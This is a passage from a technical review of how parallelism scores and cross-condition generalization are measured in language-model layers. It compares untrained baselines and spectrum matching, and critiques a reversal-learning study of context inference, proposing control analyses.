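The final PS is 0.5 both when the input has a PS of 0 and the targets have 0.8, and when the input has 0.8 and the targets have 0. Training created the parallelism in the first network and destroyed some of the input's parallelism in the second, but only the input's PS distinguishes the two cases.

With more layers, the theory predicts that PS changes gradually from the input's value to the target's, in equal steps of arctanh(PS). For example, with six hidden layers, an input PS of 0.2 and a target PS of 0.9, the first hidden layer reaches 0.37 and the last hidden layer 0.86. Small image networks qualitatively matched this prediction, with higher PS in deeper layers. A rise across layers is therefore expected if training built the structure, but copying by attention can also cause one.

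The hidden layer's PS depends more on the input in ReLU networks than in the linear theory, where perfectly parallel targets produce a PS of 1 from any input. Yang and colleagues show that with ReLU, under some further symmetry assumptions, this happens only if the input's PS is at least 0. If the input's PS is close to −1, the hidden layer's PS also ends near −1, even with perfectly parallel targets.

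This fits the contrast between Tanh and ReLU that Alleman and colleagues found in experiments. They measured inheritance directly by correlating the hidden layer's matrix of inner products between conditions with the corresponding matrices for the input and the labels. In networks with five or ten hidden layers, the correlation with the input fell with depth and the correlation with the labels rose. Tanh networks ended up closer to the labels than ReLU networks did. Image classifiers, including ResNet-18, showed the same difference between Tanh and ReLU.

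In further experiments, Alleman and colleagues traced the difference mainly to whether the activation function levels off. When they capped ReLU at 1, the networks behaved almost exactly like Tanh networks. Language models commonly use functions such as GELU, which, like ReLU, keep growing for large positive inputs. If the result carries over to language models, their layers should keep a good deal of input geometry, which would make the embedding baseline more important.

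### How well untrained transformers score

Untrained transformers do surprisingly well on measures related to decoding accuracy. *SAEBench* (2025) compared the language model Pythia-1B before and after training. Linear probes on the residual stream were 94 percent accurate in the trained model and 84 percent accurate in the untrained one. Looking only at the trained model could therefore lead one to overestimate the effect of training.

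*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which express each activation vector as a combination of a few "features". The study scored how well automatically written descriptions of the features matched the features' activity. Scores were similar for trained models and models with random weights, and fell close to chance only when random vectors replaced a trained model's input embeddings as it ran. Much of what the descriptions captured was therefore already present in the input tokens.

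Neither study measured CCGP or PS. High decoding accuracy is expected in an untrained network because even randomly placed conditions are separable. Whether untrained transformers also get high CCGP depends on the prompts, but they should when the prompts contain repeated cue words.

### Training on altered text

Random weights remove everything that training contributes, while altering the training text removes one part at a time. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 small GPT-2 models, five on simple English stories and 20 on computer code in four forms, and compared them with three untrained ones. Parra scored each model by how well a linear regression on its activations predicted brain activity in people reading or hearing language. The table gives the correlation on held-out data, averaged over layers.

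| Brain data | Random weights | Code | English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, sentences grouped by topic | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| fMRI, single sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| fMRI, spoken stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Electrodes, reading word by word | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

For single sentences, the untrained models scored 84 percent as high as the English models. On the first two datasets, the English models were significantly better than the code models. Their advantage over the untrained models was about as large but not significant after correction for multiple tests, because there were only three untrained models. Untrained networks take almost no compute to produce, so a CCGP study could easily use a hundred.

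Parra also trained models on altered versions of the stories, with three models per version, and tested them on the sentences grouped by topic.

| Change to the stories | What the change removes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.107 |
| Each content word becomes its own made-up word | Familiar word forms | 0.115 |
| Shuffled word order within sentences | Order | about 0.103 |
| Content words redrawn from the same word class | Which words occur together | about 0.100 |
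| Shuffled order and redrawn words | Both | 0.096 |

Relabelling, shuffling and redrawing each made no statistically detectable difference on their own. With three models per version, this doesn't show that the versions are equivalent. Parra makes the same point about the relabelled stories.

These scores can't be translated into CCGP or PS, because the regression is trained on many sentences and tested on others of the same kind, which is closer to ordinary decoding. The design does carry over, and it shows which alteration suits which question. Relabelling preserves how often each word occurs and which words it occurs with, so a model can learn the same word geometry under new names. If CCGP survived relabelling, with the prompts relabelled to match, that would rule out familiar spellings as the cause, but not word meaning. Redrawing words within their class is a better test of word meaning,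 because it breaks up the patterns of use that give words similar vectors.

Another of Parra's experiments shows why a hybrid's low score is hard to interpret. Copying all 12 blocks of an English model into a code model, without the English embeddings, failed to reproduce the English model's score. Copying only the first four blocks was enough when the English token and position embeddings were copied too. Blocks and embeddings adapt to each other during training, so a hybrid may score low because its parts are incompatible, rather than because the missing part contained the structure.

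### Matching scale and spectrum

An untrained network differs from a trained one in the size of its activations and in how their variance is spread across directions. Either difference could produce a gap between their scores that is unrelated to the variable.

The overall scale is easy to handle because PS does not depend on it, and dividing each layer's activations by their overall standard deviation removes its effect on the classifier. The relative scale of the network's parts matters more. If the random blocks add only small vectors to the residual stream, the embeddings dominate at every depth and the baseline inherits too much from them. The study of automated interpretability metrics addresses this by drawing each matrix's random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One version randomizes all the weights, and another randomizes all except the embeddings and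 unembeddings.

Matching the weights in this way does not match the spectrum of the activations. On the sentences grouped by topic, Parra found an effective dimension of 62 to 83 in untrained models, up to about 26 in English models, and only two or three in models trained on machine code. Training on other material therefore does not guarantee a similar spectrum either.

The spectrum affects PS because chance scores are higher and more variable in fewer dimensions. By the earlier formulas for eight conditions, chance PS averages 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.04 at an effective dimension of 83, and 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.08 at 26. If an untrained layer with the higher dimension has a PS of 0.3 and a trained layer with the lower one has 0.4, the untrained score is 6.3 standard deviations above chance and the trained score 4.5. Standardizing each score by its own null reverses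 the order because it measures how unlikely the score is by chance, not how parallel the directions are.

A more direct remedy is to give the untrained layer the trained layer's spectrum. The researcher multiplies the untrained layer's activations along principal component i by

√(λᵢ / κᵢ)

where λᵢ is the variance of the trained layer's i-th component and κᵢ that of the untrained layer's. Both should come from a large sample of other text, because rescaling by the variances of the eight centroids themselves would distort the geometry under test. Components with very little variance in the untrained layer need to be left out, or the rescaling will mostly amplify noise.

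This rescaling is a linear map, so exactly parallel directions stay parallel. When one pair of cue words marks the variable in every condition, an averaged-embedding baseline therefore has a PS of 1 whatever its spectrum. Its CCGP can still change, because stretching some directions more than others can turn a rectangle into a slanted parallelogram. Differences in spectrum thus matter most for CCGP and for intermediate values of PS, and they are not a reason to dismiss a baseline whose PS is close to 1.

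## A language-model study examined control by control

Zeng and Wang compute CCGP and PS on language models in nearly the same way that Bernardi and colleagues computed them on neurons, which makes their study a good test case for the four premises. They claim that when a model infers which hidden rules apply, its layers represent those rules in an abstract format, and that this format helps the model make the inference. Some of their evidence is strong, but the highest context scores in the study could also come from a layer that only stored the previous line of text.

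### The game and its eight conditions

Each session uses four made-up words. In each of the two contexts, every word has one correct answer, "left" or "right", which pays $25 or $5. The context switches without notice, and the correct answer then reverses for all four words. The table shows one possible assignment.

| Word | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| baf | left, $25 | right, $25 |
| teq | left, $5 | right, $5 |
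| zir | right, $25 | left, $25 |
| dru | right, $5 | left, $5 |

A session has 10 to 16 blocks of 15 to 32 trials, and the contexts alternate from block to block. The prompt contains the whole history, one line per trial. According to the study's methods, each completed line shows the correct answer and its payoff even if the model predicted the other answer. Human players who chose wrongly saw a payoff of $0. The model gets a more direct signal that the rules have changed, such as a line that pairs "baf" with "right" after many that pair it with "left".

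To test for inference, Zeng and Wang look at the next word that has not yet appeared since the switch. Each switch provides one such trial, so a session has 9 to 15 of them. A session counts as showing inference if the model's accuracy on these trials is significantly above 50 percent. For the 11 base models, about 53 of 328 sessions (16.2 percent) passed.

This label is coarse. With 12 switches, a session needs at least 10 correct answers to count as showing inference, and a model that is right 70 percent of the time reaches that in only a quarter of its sessions. The group without inference therefore probably includes sessions with a good deal of inference, which would make the differences between the groups look smaller than they are.

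For the geometry, the study uses only trials that the model got right and sorts them by context, answer and payoff. Each of the eight resulting conditions contains a single word in a single context. Only about one trial in 24 tests inference, so the scores mostly describe the layers after several lines have confirmed the current rules.

### How the study computes and tests the scores

Zeng and Wang record activations at two moments in each trial, just before the word enters the prompt and just before the answer. They concatenate the vectors from all layers except the embedding layer and the last, scale the result to norm 1, and can then keep only the principal components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance. They draw 15 trials per condition, compute the scores, and average over repeated draws. Because they scale after concatenating, layers whose activations have larger norms, usually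 the later ones in transformers, contribute more to the result.

A named variable gets a significance star if it meets three criteria:

1. Its mean score is higher in sessions with inference than in sessions without.
2. The mean with inference exceeds the 95th percentile of the null distribution.
3. The difference is significant when the session labels are shuffled, after correction for 35 dichotomies.

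The table gives the main results, with sessions without inference before the arrow and sessions with inference after it.

| Variable and moment | Decoding accuracy | CCGP | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, before the word | 0.895 → 0.921 | 0.884 → 0.911 | 0.598 → 0.702 |
| Context, after the word | 0.728 → 0.861 | 0.576 → 0.666 | 0.468 → 0.549 |
| Context, after the word, with words balanced | 0.788 → 0.862 | 0.754 → 0.850 | 0.407 → 0.495 |
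| Word, after the word | 0.994 → 0.992 | 0.994 → 0.992 | 0.966 → 0.954 |

The context scores are well above what random placement would produce. The PS values would exceed even a stricter null than the study's permuted features. A CCGP of 0.666 would be unremarkable in a single session, but this is a mean over about 53 sessions. Under random placement, that mean has a standard error of at most 0.026, so 0.666 is more than six standard errors above chance.

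It is less clear that inference is associated with a more abstract format, rather than just more information about context. After the word appears, decoding accuracy for context is 0.133 higher in sessions with inference, while CCGP is only 0.090 higher and PS 0.081 higher. In the upper third of the layers, the differences are 0.180 for decoding accuracy, 0.155 for CCGP and 0.064 for PS.

Zeng and Wang argue that the change is selective because the answer became easier to decode but its coding directions became less parallel, and because CCGP and PS for the payoff fell. The fall in CCGP is weak support, because a rise in CCGP for context forces it to fall for other variables. Comparing sessions with equal decoding accuracy for context would show whether the format also differs.

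### Before the word, no condition is new

Context CCGP is about 0.90 before the word appears, even in sessions without inference. At that point CCGP barely differs from decoding accuracy, so the score is weaker evidence for an abstract format than it appears. The conditions depend on the next word, which the program draws at random. Apart from the restriction to correct trials, the four conditions of a context are therefore random samples of the same activations, and the held-out condition contains the same kind of trials the classifier was trained on.

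The scores fit this explanation. CCGP is within about 0.01 of decoding accuracy in both groups, and a classifier can't predict the word before it appears.

PS before the word has a similar problem. All four coding directions estimate the same difference δ between the contexts, and they differ mainly because each centroid averages only 15 trials. If N is the total variance of single trials within a context and K the number of trials per condition,

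PS ≈ |δ|² / (|δ|² + 2N/K)

With K = 15, a rise in PS from 0.60 to 0.70 means that |δ|² increased from 0.20 to 0.31 times N. With 150 trials per condition, the same activations would give PS values of about 0.94 and 0.96. The reported increase is therefore evidence that the difference between contexts grew relative to the noise, not that the directions became more parallel.

A layer that stored only the previous line's word and answer, as one of eight separate flags, would score even higher. Four flags occur in context 1 and the other four in context 2, so one linear rule can read out the context. CCGP would be close to 1, because the only trials with a misleading previous line come right after a switch, and models get nearly all of those wrong. PS would be about 0.83.

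Zeng and Wang suggest that context is available early because the text history preserves the evidence. That is plausible, but it makes the score before the word weak evidence of inference. A better test would sort trials by the line just completed instead of the word to come. The layer with eight flags would then score 0.5, because a left-out condition would have a flag that was absent from the classifier's training data. A layer that retained several lines could still pass, so the strictest version would use only trials that follow the first line of a new block.

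Training and test trials also come from the same blocks. With 5 to 8 blocks per context, a layer with no information about context could reach a CCGP of 0.89 to 0.94 if each block left a trace five times as large as the noise in any one direction. Whether real traces are that large is unknown. In the higher layers, context CCGP rises from early to late in a session, which traces of constant size would not explain.

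### What the current word contributes

The study finds that, after the word appears, the word itself has a CCGP of 0.992 and a PS of 0.954 in sessions with inference, and slightly higher values in sessions without inference. The prompt is enough to explain these scores, because the model has just read the word and the same word occurs in both contexts. The scores are a useful benchmark because they show how high a variable written directly into the text can score in this setting.

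A strong code for the current word has the opposite effect on context CCGP. It lowers the score, as in the lower layers, because most splits test the classifier on words it was trained on only in the other context. The study's analysis with balanced words avoids this problem by training on two words in both contexts and testing on the other two. In that analysis, context CCGP is 0.850 with inference and 0.754 without.

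The model's upcoming answer can't inflate this result either. In the example assignment, "baf" and "teq" share an answer in each context, so a classifier trained on them could learn the answer instead of the context. But the answers for "zir" and "dru" are reversed, so that classifier would get both wrong. If the training words have different answers, the classifier can't use the answer to identify the context.

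This is the study's best evidence that context has its own code. With words balanced, context CCGP hardly changes when the word arrives, going from 0.762 to 0.754 without inference and from 0.818 to 0.850 with inference. The large drop in the standard analysis therefore probably comes from how that analysis splits the conditions. Another control supports this. When Zeng and Wang removed the directions that code for word, answer and payoff, the context scores partly recovered, but removing the same number of random directions did not have this effect.

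The design also rules out the simplest lexical explanation of how a layer could distinguish the contexts. Both contexts use the same words, and "left" and "right" are correct equally often in each, so the sum of the word vectors in the history would contain almost no information about the context. To distinguish the contexts, a layer has to connect a word with its answer.

The study cannot show how much of that connection depends on training, because it has no input baseline. It excludes the embedding layer on the grounds that this layer mainly reflects the input tokens, and neither the methods nor the extended data describe an untrained network. The embedding at the recorded position would be a poor baseline because it is identical in both contexts. Running the same prompts through transformers with random weights would be more informative.

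*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* compares a GPT-2 model further trained on walks through simulated environments with the standard GPT-2, which was trained only on ordinary text. In the further-trained model, nearby places had similar activations in a middle layer. The standard model did not show this pattern. This comparison tests the effect of the extra training. Testing the effect of all training would require a baseline with random weights.

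The comparison between sessions partly fills this gap. One program generates the prompts for both groups, and the model's predictions never enter the history. Differences in the text therefore can't easily explain why CCGP is higher in sessions with inference, even if they contribute to its overall level.

### Larger models, more inference

However, larger models show inference more often, and the permutation test, as the study describes it, does not correct for model size. Suppose half of the sessions come from large models and show inference 28 percent of the time, and the other half come from small models and show it 4 percent of the time. Large models then provide 88 percent of the sessions with inference but only 43 percent of those without. If context CCGP were 0.20 higher in large-model sessions than in small-model sessions, it would average 0.09 higher in sessions with inference than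 in those without, about the reported difference, even if CCGP were unrelated to inference within each model.

We can't tell from the published correlations whether this happened. After the word appears, the rank correlation with model size is 0.49 for context CCGP and 0.40 for PS, and neither is significant with only 11 models. Before the word appears, the correlation for PS is 0.66, which is significant.

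Correcting for the number of parameters would not be enough, because models of equal size can differ in ability. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared how changes in the prompt shift the activations of words in different models. The similarity between a model's shifts and those of Qwen2.5-32B correlated at 0.78 with the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but only at 0.31 with its size. Shuffling the labels within each model would control for both size and ability. Models that always or never show inference would then contribute nothing, so the test would need many sessions from models that sometimes show it.

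The study also compares correct and wrong trials within the sessions that show inference, which largely avoids the problem of model size. Context scores were lower on wrong trials, especially PS. However, models get almost every first trial after a switch wrong, and at that point nothing in the prompt indicates the new context. Those trials are labeled with the new context, but their activations belong to the old one.

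Wrong trials are also scarce in such sessions. Filling eight conditions with 15 trials each would take 120 wrong trials, so the procedure probably draws many of them repeatedly. Repeated draws make the centroids noisier and lower PS. A fair comparison would match correct and wrong trials by their position in the block and use equal numbers of distinct trials.

Zeng and Wang ran two further checks, and context scores were still higher with inference in both. One removed the features that responded most strongly to context, answer or payoff, and the other equalized the lengths of the activation vectors. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few very active units, but neither check addresses model size or shared blocks.

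### What the two kinds of training add

Zeng and Wang also trained a small set of weights added to the models. One version learned to predict answers and payoffs in new sessions of the game. The other, GeoStruct, was trained only to make the coding directions parallel. Here are the results for both, with context scores averaged over all layers where the study reports them.

| | Base models | Trained on sessions | Trained on geometry |
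|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with inference | 16.2% | 76.1% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on the first inference trial | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Context decoding accuracy | 0.750 | 0.869 | – |
| Context CCGP | 0.591 | 0.666 | – |
| Context PS | 0.481 | 0.638 | – |

The training sessions used different made-up words from the evaluation, so the models did not simply memorize the answers. Model size can't explain the improvement because the trained models started from the same base models. The same program generated the prompts before and after training, so the rise in the context scores is good evidence that learning can build some of this geometry.

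This is weaker evidence that the geometry produces the inference, because training could improve both separately. One control would be to train models on games in the same format, but with an unrelated set of rules after each switch. These models would become equally familiar with the text but would have no reusable context to learn. If their PS rose less than that of the original models, that would link the geometry to the two contexts.

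GeoStruct addresses causation more directly. For context, its loss takes the four differences between conditions that share an answer and a payoff, and penalizes the angles between them. It does the same for answer and payoff. If dᵢ are the four difference vectors for context, the corresponding part of the loss is essentially

L = Σ (1 − cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)), summed over the six pairs

The mean of the six cosines is 1 − L/6, which is PS with a fixed pairing. The study's PS uses the best pairing, so it is at least this high. Reducing the loss therefore raises PS on the training data by definition. When the higher layers were supervised, their PS reached about 0.87, which shows that the training worked and its effect carried over to new sessions. This isn't independent evidence that inference requires parallel directions. CCGP isn't fully independent evidence either, because parallel directions favour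 generalization when the noise is well behaved.

The change in behaviour is independent evidence, since the loss never scores the model's output. The effect also depended on which layers the loss was applied to. Applying it only to the lower layers raised accuracy on the first inference trial by 0.048, which was not significant after correction. Applying it to the middle layers raised accuracy by 0.166, and to the higher layers by 0.206. Exposure to the game's text alone therefore doesn't explain the gain.

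But the loss uses the correct context, answer and payoff for every trial. Making "left" minus "right" parallel across contexts requires the layer to separate the words whose answer is currently "left" from those whose answer is "right", so the training provides information about the correct answers just before the model has to give one. The improvement could come from the answer part of the loss, with the context part contributing little.

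The target geometry also differs from the one Zeng and Wang associate with successful inference, in which the context shift is similar for every word. Suppose the eight conditions form a perfect cube, with context shift c and answer shift r of equal length. In the example assignment, moving from context 1 to context 2 shifts "baf" and "teq" by c + r, but "zir" and "dru" by c − r. These two shifts are perpendicular, so PS is only 1/3 when each pair consists of the same word in the two contexts.

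Separate training runs for context, answer and payoff would show which part of the loss matters. A stricter control would keep the loss but assign the eight conditions to the corners of the cube at random. If inference improved as much with the random assignment, the gain would not come from the geometry of context.

### Other language-model studies

Yang and colleagues show that a PS of 1 is equivalent to one exact form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which changing a concept moves the activations in the same direction in every context. Many studies of language models therefore test a closely related property without computing PS.

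Researchers can interpret similar amounts of parallelism very differently, as the results of Hu and colleagues show. They measured how the activations of about 1,000 words shifted when a neutral prompt was replaced with one about, for example, the word's category or typical situation. The shifts typically deviated from their average direction by 38 to 50 degrees, which implies a mean cosine of about 0.4 to 0.6 between two words' shifts if the deviations are unrelated.

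Zeng and Wang report context PS values similar to those of Hu and colleagues, but they emphasize the shared direction, while Hu and colleagues emphasize that each word moves differently. The values are not strictly comparable, because noise in the centroids lowers PS in the reversal task. But the prompts of Hu and colleagues differ only in their template, so this degree of parallelism can arise without the model inferring any hidden rules.

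Xu and colleagues also apply PS to language models, averaging it over pairs of concepts between two prompt contexts, but their main measure compares whole similarity matrices. As they added examples to the prompt, the model's accuracy rose together with the match between its current and final similarity structures (rank correlation 0.976). Since more examples can improve both, the correlation does not show that accuracy depends on the structure.

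*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the logic of CCGP but does not compute the score. It trains probes to distinguish ways of framing maths and exam questions, then tests them on trivia questions. Mean accuracy for the Qwen models was 0.81, which the study attributes to "a task-general internal variable". But the trivia prompts used the same framing templates as the training prompts, so a probe that detected only the templates' words would transfer equally well. Some of the best probes were also in the first layers, where the input words have the most direct influence.

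*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, 2025) varies the prompt format and gets a more selective result. In a small set of attention heads, representations of concepts such as "antonym" stayed the same across formats, but those of "previous" and "next" did not. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) shows why such a failure can be hard to interpret. Different tasks placed numbers in different subspaces but kept similar relations between them, and linear maps could often convert one arrangement into another. A classifier trained on one task could therefore fail on another even though the model had preserved the relations between numbers.

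### Tests for the remaining doubts

For the reversal task, the most useful new test would hold out both words and blocks at once. A classifier would learn context from two words in some blocks and be tested on the other two words in different blocks. The existing recordings should be enough.

Using more words per session would make the test stronger. Wójcik and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish two contexts using one set of stimuli and tested it on another. After learning, context decoding generalized across the sets. A language-model version could use eight words per session, four for training the classifier and four for testing it. The training and test words have to come from the same session, because nothing links "context 1" in one session to "context 1" in another when the words are new and arbitrary.

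| Doubt | Analysis | Result that would support abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions before the word are random samples | Sort trials by the previous line and leave out one word–answer pair per context | CCGP stays high, including right after a switch |
| Training and test trials share blocks | Leave out words and blocks together | Context CCGP stays near 0.85 |
| The prompt itself carries the geometry | Score the previous-line flags and untrained transformers under the same splits | The trained layers score clearly higher |
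| Larger models infer more often | Shuffle session labels within each model | CCGP is still higher with inference |
| Wrong trials cluster after switches | Match correct and wrong trials by position and number | Context scores are still lower on wrong trials |
| GeoStruct teaches the answers | Train on context alone and on an arbitrary cube | Inference improves with context but not with the arbitrary cube |

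None of these analyses shows whether the model uses the context direction when it answers. One test would be to replace the context component of an activation with its value from the other context, just before a word that has not yet appeared since the switch. If the model uses that component, its answer should reverse for every word, while replacing a random component of equal size should have little effect.
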